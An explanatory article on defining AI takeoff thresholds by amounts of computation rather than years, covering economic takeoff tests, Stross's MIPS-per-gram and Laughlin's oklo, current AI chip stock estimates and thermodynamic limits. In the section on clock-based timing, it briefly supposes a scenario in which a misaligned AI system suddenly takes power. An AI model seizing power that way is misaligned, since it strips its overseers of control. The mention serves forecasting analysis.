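# Measuring AI Takeoff Thresholds in Computation Instead of Calendar Time

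## Takeoff, clocks and units of computation

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from substantially useful to far beyond human ability. Some writers instead define it by its effects, as the period in which AI makes the world change very rapidly. Most forecasts give its length in months or years. A smaller group of authors sets the threshold as an amount of computation, measured in operations per gram of matter, operations per joule of energy, or operations spent on training an AI system. To convert such a threshold into a date, a forecaster must also assume how fast the world's stock of computers will grow.

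### Timing a takeoff by the clock

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Measuring these durations requires identifying when a takeoff starts and ends, but the research group AI Impacts points out that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

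Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 based only on economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A takeoff that is slow by this test could still be moderate in Bostrom's classification. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson (2023) recast the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If world output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In his historical data, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of about 2 to 3, and the five since then all had ratios below 2. His best guess for the AI transition was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with more than a 20% chance of one above 8.

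Christiano's test uses a ratio of doubling times, which has no unit, so it is already partly independent of calendar time. Davidson finds the test less arbitrary but harder to think about than a plain duration, such as the time for annual growth to rise from 5% to 20%.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic output as a proxy for takeoff speed, and Davidson accepts that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. He therefore separates a *capabilities takeoff* from an *impact takeoff*, and says either could be faster. In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a misaligned system suddenly takes power.

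Even without such obstacles, the test can give an odd result. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* supposes that AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and that its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, with human output constant, AI climbs from 1/81 of human output to equality, and total output grows by a factor of 1.98. Because this is just short of a doubling, steady exponential growth in AI output counts as a fast takeoff.

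*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* also criticizes the vocabulary. A takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense may bring powerful AI earlier, because weaker systems have already sped things up. One suggestion in that discussion is to speak of "long duration" and "short duration" takeoffs.

### The singularity as a limit of prediction

An older approach places the threshold at the point beyond which an observer can no longer foresee events. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would be "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that writers who tried to extrapolate technology seriously had met the problem first, as "an opaque wall across the future". In mathematics, a singularity is a quantity that becomes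 infinite in finite time. Vinge used the word for the point where prediction fails, which can happen without any quantity becoming infinite.

Vinge's argument was about speed of computation. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, and machines would run those simulations faster still. Yet he gave his forecast in years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based those dates largely on the trend in computer hardware.

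Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's claims on the Extropians email list, and Vinge joined in. He reduced the idea to two points. Superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues, and progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He treated "hard" and "soft" takeoffs as separate scenarios, either of which would fit these points. Robin Hanson, an economist, complained that this left almost nothing specific to analyse. The complaint has some merit, because "prediction fails" doesn't specify a quantity that anyone could measure to tell how close that point is.

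### Five quantities that go by the name of computation

Computation can be measured in several ways. The basic unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures the rate of work, in operations per second. The two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, but people often confuse them because the abbreviations are nearly identical.

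Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a precision common in AI work, is a convenient unit for present-day values. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the cumulative stock of AI chips is equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the estimate to January 2026 and reports that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power. Most of the values below are calculated from these figures and are accurate to within a factor of about two.

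| Quantity | Unit | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | FLOP | All those chips running flat out for a year | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Rate | FLOP/s | All those chips together | 1.5 × 10²² |
| Density | FLOP/s per gram | The same rate spread over the mass of the Earth | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | The same rate divided by 10 gigawatts | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Training compute | FLOP | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model of 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

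Density is the most ambiguous of these because it depends on which system's mass is used, so a density figure is meaningless unless the system is named. Davidson cites 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a standard median estimate for the human brain. Dividing that by a brain's 1.4 kilograms gives about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per gram, some seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the figure for the Earth.

Training compute is measured in the same unit as the total but covers a single project. Llama's training took less than a ten-thousandth of what the world's AI chips could do in a year. A site with 300,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's figure for the largest data centre of June 2025, could repeat the training in about four days at 40% of peak speed. Authors interested in capability often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency, relative to a reference year, and call the product effective compute.

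The quantities also grow at different speeds, so the choice between them matters for any forecast. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months. Together, these rates imply that operations per joule at the record sites double only about every two years. At these rates, reaching a threshold a thousandfold away, or about ten doublings, would take about six years if the threshold measured the largest site's computing power and nearly twenty if it measured operations per joule.

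### From an amount of computation to a date

The computation done by a given time is the rate summed over time. If r(t) is the rate at time t, the total from now until T is

C(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt,

and a threshold C* falls due at whatever T makes C(T) equal to C*. The threshold fixes the area under a curve. How soon the area fills up depends on the curve.

If one unit of computation is everything the world's computers do in a year at today's rate, and that rate doubles every year, the total after T years is (2ᵀ − 1)/ln 2 units. The world's computers would then reach a threshold of about 1,476 units in ten years. If growth accelerates, so that the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before it, they reach the same threshold in 7.0 years. If the rate doubles steadily every two years, they take 18 years.

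| Path of the rate | Years to the threshold | Years to a threshold ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 18.0 | 24.6 |
| Doubles every year | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| First doubling takes a year, each later one 10% less | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The doubling times on the accelerating path (1 year, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) add up to exactly ten years, so the rate would become infinite when the steady path reaches the threshold. This is a mathematical singularity, and physical limits would have to break the pattern before then.

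The last column shows how far the date moves if the threshold is wrong by a factor of ten: more than six years on the slowest path and one year on the accelerating one. Errors of that size are modest for this field. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which one minority put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power, while another suspected a gap of as much as ten. The difference between them, seven orders of magnitude, amounts to 23 years if computation doubles annually.

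According to Epoch AI, growth in quarterly additions of AI computing capacity slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A thousandfold rise in those additions would take 3.9 years at the first rate and 7.5 years at the second. Epoch AI also reports that the total installed stock, a separate measure, tripled in 2025.

### Why change the unit

Two reasons make the exercise attractive. One is that computation may track change better than years do. If machines do most of the thinking, a year in which they perform a thousand times more operations should hold more events than the year before, and a forecaster who counts operations would see an even series where the calendar shows an explosion. Vinge imagined a mind locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly, for whom a week outside would be an age. (Whether the threshold looks the same to slow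 and fast observers is a separate matter.)

In a debate with the programmer Hal Finney and others, Hanson raised two facts against a close link between computation and change. Economic progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while human brains, the processors involved, ran at the same speed throughout. During the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster but growth hardly changed. Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the total, and proposed comparing all computer power with all brainpower. By Davidson's estimate for the brain, eight billion people provide 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and the AI chips of January 2026 provide roughly a five-hundredth of that. Finney's reply is therefore still tenable on that estimate, but it also means that the close link remains a conjecture about the future. Hanson doubted that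 the change would be dramatic even when computer power overtook brainpower. If computer power dominated the economy and kept growing at its 1990s pace, he expected the economy to double perhaps every two years.

The other reason is that a threshold in computation may stay the same even if budgets change. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show how much a forecast date can depend on spending. They forecast the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model it depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, not on the year. If OpenAI's computing continues on its 2018–2025 trend, agents manage month-long tasks in 2029. On OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow from about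 2028, they manage them in 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. The effect of spending matters more here than the dates themselves, which have aged. The model starts from a horizon that doubles every seven months, but METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and horizon on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only the compute varies. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that remained after adjusting for differences between models and benchmarks. The curve flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider the result decisive.

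Their forecast also assumes that better algorithms come only from more experimental computing, which not everyone will accept. This assumption rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI researchers keep improving AI software on the hardware they already have. If human or AI research labour matters much, algorithms will keep improving without new chips, and the physical computation needed for a given milestone will keep falling. A pause in hardware growth would then delay the milestone by less than one would estimate from FLOP alone. Tom Davidson's threshold in effective compute includes these gains, so his unit depends on an estimate of how fast software improves.

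## Charles Stross and Greg Laughlin on computation per gram of matter

Two older thresholds depend only on a count of operations and a mass, not on software. Charles Stross, a British science-fiction writer, put one in a novel, and Greg Laughlin, an American astronomer, proposed the other on his blog. Both calculate a computation density by dividing the computers' operating rate by the mass of the system that contains them. Both set the threshold at a density of one, though their units differ by a factor of at least a million.

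### Stross's one MIPS per gram

Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) includes short bulletins on the state of the world, and one in the second chapter projects when the solar system will reach 1 MIPS per gram. MIPS stands for million instructions per second, and an instruction is one step of a processor's program, such as adding two numbers. The bulletin puts the combined mass of the planets at about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms. Women give birth to 45,000 babies a day, whose brains add 10²³ MIPS of processing power, and factories turn out thirty million microprocessors a day, which add another 10²³. In ten months machines will account for most of the new capacity, and about ten years later the solar system will reach 1 MIPS per gram. After that comes the singularity, which the bulletin describes as "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless".

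Computation per gram of matter adds a measurable quantity to Vinge's singularity, which partly answers Hanson's complaint because people can check the calculations.

The measure uses grams because the hero, Manfred, regards matter that doesn't compute as waste. warrenellis.ltd's *morning computer making the moon compute* quotes a passage in which he calls the solar system a dead loss, wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars for raw material, and proposes to measure "the MIPS per milligram". That density shows how far the conversion of matter into computers has progressed.

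Stross puts the planets' mass at 2 × 10³⁰ grams, so the threshold is 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS, or 2 × 10³⁶ instructions per second. Including the Sun increases the mass about a thousandfold and raises the threshold to 2 × 10³³ MIPS. The bulletin mentions only the planets, so the lower figure is the natural reading.

The figure for brains is implausibly high. Dividing 10²³ MIPS among 45,000 babies gives each newborn 2.2 × 10¹⁸ MIPS, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ instructions per second. If an instruction and a FLOP are roughly the same amount of work, that is about two billion times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Davidson cites for a human brain. About 360,000 babies are actually born each day, but using that number would reduce the gap by less than one of its nine orders of magnitude. The figure for microprocessors is also implausibly high, with each one equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s.

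A mistake in the unit might explain some of this. If 10²³ meant instructions per second, each microprocessor would equal 1.7 H100s, a good guess to have made in 2001, when the chapter first ran as a magazine story, and each brain would run at about two thousand times Davidson's figure. But the novel keeps to the larger numbers. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, which collects the bulletins, includes one from the fourth chapter in which nearly nine billion people provide 10²⁸ MIPS, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ MIPS each. This is within a factor of two of the figure for each newborn.

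The timetable, however, is consistent. If the factories' daily output f has long doubled every T days, their total output so far is fT/ln 2. With f at 10²³ MIPS and T at 230 days, that is 3.3 × 10²⁵ MIPS. Ten years allow nearly sixteen doublings, which multiply the total by about 60,000 and bring it to 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS, the threshold for the planets. In the fourth chapter, Stross has the number of processors doubling every twenty million seconds, or 231 days. He may have calculated this, or the match may be a coincidence. Including the Sun would require a doubling time of about 137 days. If the 10²³ meant instructions per second, the doubling time for the planets alone would have to be about 99 days.

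The figures in the later chapters work better if the Sun's mass is included, although the second chapter's work better without it. By the fourth chapter, the solar system has passed 1 MIPS per gram, and its total stands at 10³³ MIPS "and rising". That is 500 MIPS per gram if only the planets' mass is counted, far beyond the threshold, and 0.5 with the Sun included, just short of it. (The bulletin also puts the processors at ten thousand times the power of humanity, which makes 10³² MIPS rather than 10³³.) A decade later the density is about 1,000 MIPS per gram and has stopped rising, because nearly all the remaining matter lies out of reach beneath the planets' crusts. Counting only the planets, the density has just doubled in ten years, although processors were doubling every seven or eight months. With the Sun included, it has risen two-thousandfold, which would take about seven years at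 that pace.

### The oklo

In 2014 Laughlin, an astronomer, proposed a unit called the oklo, equal to one artificial bit operation per second per gram of system mass. A bit operation is one elementary change or comparison of a bit, and Laughlin counts about 100 of them per FLOP. The unit is named after Oklo in Gabon, where natural nuclear reactors ran in a uranium seam about two billion years ago.

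His first estimate was for the world's data centres. He assumed that they used 2% of the 20,000 terawatt-hours of electricity that the world consumed in a year, and that they were all as efficient as Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer, which ran at 33.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 17.8 megawatts. This gave 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations a year.

Two of the numbers in Laughlin's working are wrong. He gave the energy as 1.4 × 10²⁴ ergs, but 2% of 20,000 terawatt-hours is 1.4 × 10²⁵. He also converted the operations into 70 moles per second (a mole is 6 × 10²³ of anything), when the correct figure is about 0.016. Neither error affected his result, which was a little over a millionth of an oklo. The correct energy does yield 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year, and dividing that by the number of seconds in a year and the Earth's mass of 6 × 10²⁷ grams gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ oklo. Using 70 moles per second would have given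 0.007 oklo.

He then guessed, without deriving the number, that a system's computing might begin to have effects that astronomers could see at around 1 oklo. His suggestions for where to look included Dyson spheres, which are hypothetical shells of solar collectors around a star, and fragments of computers that impacts had scattered into space. He and two high-school students had already searched an infrared sky survey for objects at room temperature. They found many, but the objects turned out to be old stars wrapped in dust.

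Later in 2014 Laughlin dropped the word "artificial" from the definition, reasoning that the Oklo reactors had blurred the line between natural and engineered. The definition then covered living things, and he estimated their contribution from the copying of DNA. The biosphere produces about 10¹⁸ grams of wet biomass a year, which at a nanogram per cell makes 10²⁷ new cells. Each new cell requires copying about a billion base pairs of DNA, and Laughlin assumes ten bit operations per base pair. That gives 10³⁷ bit operations a year, or 3 × 10²⁹ a second. Dividing by the Earth's mass gives about 50 oklo.

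The estimate depends less on the type of cell than it might seem. A typical gut bacterium has only about 4.6 million base pairs, but it weighs about a picogram, a thousandth as much as Laughlin's cell. So a gram of these bacteria holds four or five times as much DNA as a gram of his cells, and a biosphere made entirely of the bacteria would run at a little over 200 oklo.

Laughlin returned to the oklo in mid-2025, conceding that the unit had "gained zero traction in any community". In *the singularity* (2025) he estimated that all the world's artificial computing, including phones, was equivalent to 30 million H100s. At 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 100 bit operations per FLOP, that is 6 × 10²⁴ bit operations a second, or 0.001 oklo. This was 50,000 times less than the biosphere's computation, which he thought fit with boreal forest being easy to find on Google Earth and data centres being hard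 to find. He also restated his threshold, saying that things start to get interesting "on a planet" when it passes 1 oklo.

### The reading in 2026

Laughlin called his 30 million a ballpark figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The second figure is the total sold by the middle of 2025, when Laughlin made his estimate. It is lower than his 30 million partly because Epoch AI doesn't count chips for gaming, self-driving cars or phones.

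Over the following year, Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations. Applying that growth to the 12 million H100 equivalents gives about 31 million by mid-2026. By then, AI chips alone had reached the total that Laughlin had estimated for all computers on Earth a year earlier.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a reference rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for one H100. Laughlin used nearly the same rate but labelled it as BF16, a 16-bit format in which the chip performs only about half as many operations on ordinary dense matrices. At the 8-bit rate, 31 million H100s perform 6.1 × 10²² operations per second, or 6.1 × 10²⁴ bit operations per second, so the Earth is again at 0.001 oklo.

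Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing capacity. It counts each chip at its theoretical peak rate, includes chips not yet installed, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two, or 1.5 in either direction. An error of that size would move the date of any threshold by about five months at current growth rates.

According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart repeated that figure in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, measured faster growth in the total stock, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth over the latest year implies a doubling time of 8.7 months, so the nine-month figure is the better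 guide for now. The table starts from mid-2026 and treats one of Stross's instructions as equal to one FLOP.

| Threshold | Mass in the denominator | Doublings left | Years at nine months each | Years at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 oklo | Earth | 9.9 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 50 oklo | Earth | 15.6 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 1 oklo | Solar system | 28.3 | 21 | 17 |
| 1 MIPS per gram | Planets | 45 | 34 | 26 |
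| 1 MIPS per gram | Solar system | 55 | 41 | 32 |

On the slower path, the Earth reaches 1 oklo around the end of 2033 and matches Laughlin's estimate for the biosphere early in 2038. These dates assume the present trend continues and don't account for the electricity that a thousandfold increase would need.

Short-term extrapolations of this trend have held up so far. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected growth of 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That implies about 34 million in mid-2026, close to the 31 million above. The agreement is partly luck, because two errors seem to have offset each other. If the stock tripled in 2025 to reach 20 million, it began that year at under 7 million, so the forecast started too high and grew too slowly.

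Press reports can blur the difference between growth in the number of chips and growth in computing power. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues write that 20 million AI chips will double in number every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. You's doubling time is for computing power, and the number of chips should grow more slowly because each generation is faster than the last.

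Stross's growth rate fits these figures well, since his doubling time of 231 days, or 7.6 months, lies between Emberson's and You's. But the novel's starting point is too high. The machines in its second chapter already have about half a billion times the capacity of the AI chips of mid-2026, and reaching that level would take almost 22 years at nine months per doubling.

### Which mass to divide by

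The solar system has about 330,000 times the mass of the Earth, nearly all of it in the Sun. With the same computers, the figure is 0.001 oklo for the Earth and 3 × 10⁻⁹ oklo for the solar system. This difference comes entirely from the choice of mass and equals 18 doublings, or nearly 14 years at nine months per doubling.

Laughlin seems to have changed the mass he divides by between his two statements of the threshold. In 2014 he wrote about effects that an astronomer might see in "a given system" and gave figures for both the Earth and the solar system. By 2025 he was writing about planets. One oklo is 2 × 10³³ bit operations a second for the solar system and 6 × 10²⁷ for the Earth. If visible effects begin at the solar system's rate, we can't infer whether they also begin at the Earth's.

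Smaller systems have far higher readings. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and runs at about 10¹³ oklo. A human brain, on Davidson's estimate, runs at 7 × 10¹³ oklo. Any system that consists mostly of computers or brains passed the threshold long ago, so a reading near 1 oklo mainly reflects how much inert rock or gas someone has counted as part of the system.

Dividing by mass does allow comparison between worlds of different sizes, much as income per head allows comparison between countries, and an astronomer who surveys many planets needs such a measure. But a telescope detects a distant planet's total output of light and heat. Jupiter has 318 times the mass of the Earth, so identical computers would score 318 times lower on Laughlin's scale if they orbited Jupiter instead of the Earth, yet they would look just as bright.

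The mass matters more in Stross's measure, because his characters intend to turn all of it into computers. In the story, the density stops rising at 1,000 MIPS per gram because machines have used up the matter within reach, and it can rise again only when somebody takes the large planets apart. A civilisation that leaves its planet's core alone has no such reason to count the core's mass. The Earth's crust holds less than 1% of the planet's mass, so dividing by the crust alone would raise every reading more than a hundredfold.

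### What counts as an operation

Laughlin applied the same rule of 100 bit operations per FLOP in 2014 to Tianhe-2, whose speed rating refers to 64-bit numbers, and in 2025 to chips working at much lower precision. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes 53 × 53, or 2,809, one-bit products, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes at most 64. His estimate of artificial computation rose by a factor of between 100 and 600 from 2014 to 2025, depending on how much the personal devices missing from the first estimate had contributed. Some of that rise came from counting lower-precision operations at the same rate as 64-bit ones.

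Arithmetic is also only part of what a chip does. Li's title refers to a different measure, the capacity to run AI models that carry out long tasks (agentic inference), which grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the finding, explains that Epoch AI bases this index on an estimate of how many requests a chip could serve at once if each had 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. The index therefore depends on memory size, memory speed and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Nvidia's recent GB300 chip scores eight times as high on it as the older H200, but its lead in peak 8-bit operations is much smaller.

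At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles every five and a half months, and ten doublings take about four and a half years instead of seven and a half. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should bring a gain of only about 2.2-fold per chip over the GB300. The index is theoretical, and in a test with one large model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

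Copying DNA is closer to moving data than to doing arithmetic, which matters for Laughlin's comparison between machines and life. A cell that divides makes a second copy of a sequence it already had. If that counts as computation, so should every transfer between a chip's memory and its processor, every backup and every streamed film. Laughlin's total for artificial computation leaves these out, so his factor of 50,000 compares copying in the biosphere with arithmetic in machines.

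He might reply that evolution searches for better designs through occasional copying errors and natural selection, so the whole process computes something even if a single copy doesn't. Vinge made a similar comparison between the speeds of natural selection and human thought. But this argument would apply only to the copies that selection acts on. Most cell divisions in an animal or a tree replace or add tissue and pass nothing on to offspring.

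Even within the cell, DNA copying is a small part of the information-handling chemistry. To build a protein, a cell reads a genetic message and picks one of twenty amino acids for each link in a chain. An average link weighs 110 daltons (1.8 × 10⁻²² grams), so if protein makes up a twentieth of Laughlin's 10¹⁸ grams of biomass, the biosphere adds about 2.7 × 10³⁸ links a year. At ten bit operations per link, the number Laughlin allows per base pair, that is about 14,000 oklo, or about 270 times the figure for DNA.

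| What is doing the operations | Bit operations per second | Oklo, using the Earth's mass |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2014 | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 0.0000016 |
| AI chips sold by mid-2026 | 6.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.001 |
| Eight billion human brains, on Davidson's estimate | 8 × 10²⁶ | 0.13 |
| Cells copying DNA | 3 × 10²⁹ | 50 |
| Cells building proteins | 9 × 10³¹ | 14,000 |

Laughlin's revised definition refers to bit operations in the service of computation. This phrase could exclude protein building, because it makes the purpose of an operation matter. The same criterion could also exclude DNA copying, and dropping the word "artificial" was meant to avoid questions about purpose.

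### Whether anything happens at one

One MIPS per gram is a round number only because people use grams and seconds. If Stross had used kilograms, a threshold of one MIPS per kilogram would have been a thousand times lower, and the solar system would have reached it ten doublings sooner. A real transition could still fall near a round number by chance, but there would have to be a reason to expect it there. Stross doesn't explain why the density of computation should make the future hard to foresee.

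A comparison with robotics suggests that Stross's threshold is modest. *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, an essay on the design of future robots, gives 1,000 MIPS as just enough for a moving robot to build a coarse map. At Stross's threshold, a kilogram of planet would have that much computing power on average. A kilogram of human brain has about 700,000 times more, by Davidson's estimate.

Events in the novel also remain understandable after the solar system passes 1 MIPS per gram. The bulletin at that point describes the solar system as "still pretty dumb", though no longer dumb all over. Humans are already in orbit around Jupiter, and the narrator remarks that nobody had predicted this even five years earlier, but that is an ordinary failure of forecasting. Stross waits until the next chapter, after the density has levelled off at a thousand times the threshold, to welcome readers to "the moment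 of maximum change", and he saves the title "Singularity" for the last third of the book. He may have softened the effect because fiction needs a narrator who can follow events. SF Encyclopedia lists *Accelerando* among the stories that get around the difficulty of portraying an incomprehensible intelligence by showing it from outside.

The one case that supports Laughlin's threshold, early life on Earth, is weak. If DNA copying counts, life presumably took the Earth past 1 oklo billions of years ago, and it went on to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, a change that an astronomer could see from another star. But the oxygen came from photosynthesis and had little to do with how much DNA the microbes copied. Human civilisation is a case against the threshold. All human brains together run at 0.13 oklo, nearly 400 times below the copying of DNA, yet they have produced farms, cities and radio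 signals. A planet can evidently become interesting at a tenth of an oklo if the operations are of the right kind.

Comparing computers with brains avoids some of these difficulties, because the mass cancels. Hal Finney suggested this comparison in the 1998 debate with Hanson. On Davidson's estimate, the AI chips of mid-2026 provide about 1/130 of all human brainpower. (The earlier figure of 1/500 for January 2026 used a smaller stock of chips and the 16-bit rate.) If their computing power doubles every nine months, they would match human brainpower after seven more doublings, in late 2031. If the estimate for the brain is ten times too low, the date moves to the spring of 2034.

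## Computation per joule and the limits set by physics

The estimate that the Earth will reach 1 oklo around the end of 2033 assumes that there will be enough electricity. The amount needed depends on how many operations a computer performs per joule. Engineers have raised this number for decades, but physics limits how high it can go.

Energy limits computation in two ways. Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer must release when it erases a bit. The Margolus–Levitin bound is the highest number of operations per second that a system can perform with the energy it contains, which it does not have to use up.

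### Heat from erased bits

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published his principle in 1961. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. Thermodynamics doesn't allow the total entropy (roughly, a count of the possible states) to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the surroundings are at temperature T, that requires heat of at least

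E = kT ln 2,

or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm day. One joule therefore allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Ordinary logic gates also lose information. An AND gate takes two bits and returns one. Three different pairs of inputs give the output 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. Engineers call such gates irreversible, and Landauer's limit applies only to them.

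The minimum heat from erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so computing takes less energy somewhere cold. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, argues that an advanced civilisation might compute far from its star, where the temperature approaches the 2.7 kelvin of the cosmic microwave background. Erasing a bit there could take about 1/110 of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin. Refrigerating a computer on Earth doesn't save energy. To move heat Q from a chip at temperature T₁ into a room at T₂, even an ideal refrigerator needs work of Q(T₂/T₁ − 1). Adding this to the heat from the chip gives a total of kT₂ ln 2 per bit, the same as if the chip had run at room temperature.

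### Speed from stored energy

The Margolus–Levitin bound comes from quantum mechanics. To perform an operation, a computer must change from one state to an orthogonal one, meaning a state that can be reliably distinguished from the first. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this change takes a minimum amount of time, which depends on the system's average energy E above its lowest possible energy.

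An appendix to *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels Eₙ with weights pₙ that add up to one. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ),

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The two states are orthogonal when S(t) is zero. For any x that isn't negative,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

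Setting x to Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the levels gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

If S is zero, both its real and imaginary parts are zero, so t ≥ πħ/2E. A system can therefore pass through at most 2E/πħ distinguishable states per second, or 6 × 10³³ for each joule it contains.

An older bound has the same form but uses the spread in energy instead of the average. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) reports that the two bounds coincide when the spread equals the average, and that some states then reach them exactly.

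The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum for a one-kilogram computer. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, counts the computer's entire mass as energy:

E = mc² = 1 × (3.00 × 10⁸)² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules

2E/πħ = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Splitting the work among more processors doesn't change the total number of operations per second. With N logic gates, each gets 1/N of the energy and runs at 1/N of the speed.

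Real laptops are far slower, partly because almost all of their energy is in the mass of their particles and partly because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. Lloyd notes that some quantum logic gates already run at the maximum speed for their energy. However, that calculation counts only the energy the bit exchanges with an applied field and leaves out the mass of the apparatus, so these gates are still far below 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

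By Laughlin's figures, an H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁷ bit operations per second, and it draws about 700 watts. If each operation erases one bit, Landauer's limit sets a minimum of 0.6 milliwatts for the same work at 300 kelvin. The Margolus–Levitin bound requires only that the chip contain 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about the energy of eighty photons of visible light. Landauer's limit will therefore restrict conventional computers long before the Margolus–Levitin bound does.

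### The power needed for each density threshold

An H100 uses 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit operation, about 1.2 million times Landauer's limit. The table below uses both values to calculate the power needed for Laughlin's and Stross's thresholds. Neither published these power figures. As before, one of Stross's instructions counts as one FLOP, or 100 bit operations.

| Threshold | Bit operations per second | Power with H100s | Power at Landauer's limit, 300 kelvin |
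|---|---|---|---|
| 1 oklo, Earth | 6 × 10²⁷ | 21 terawatts | 17 megawatts |
| 50 oklo, Earth | 3 × 10²⁹ | 1,050 terawatts | 860 megawatts |
| 1 oklo, solar system | 2 × 10³³ | 7 × 10¹⁸ watts | 6 × 10¹² watts |
| 1 MIPS per gram, planets | 2 × 10³⁸ | 7 × 10²³ watts | 6 × 10¹⁷ watts |
| 1 MIPS per gram, solar system | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 7 × 10²⁶ watts | 6 × 10²⁰ watts |

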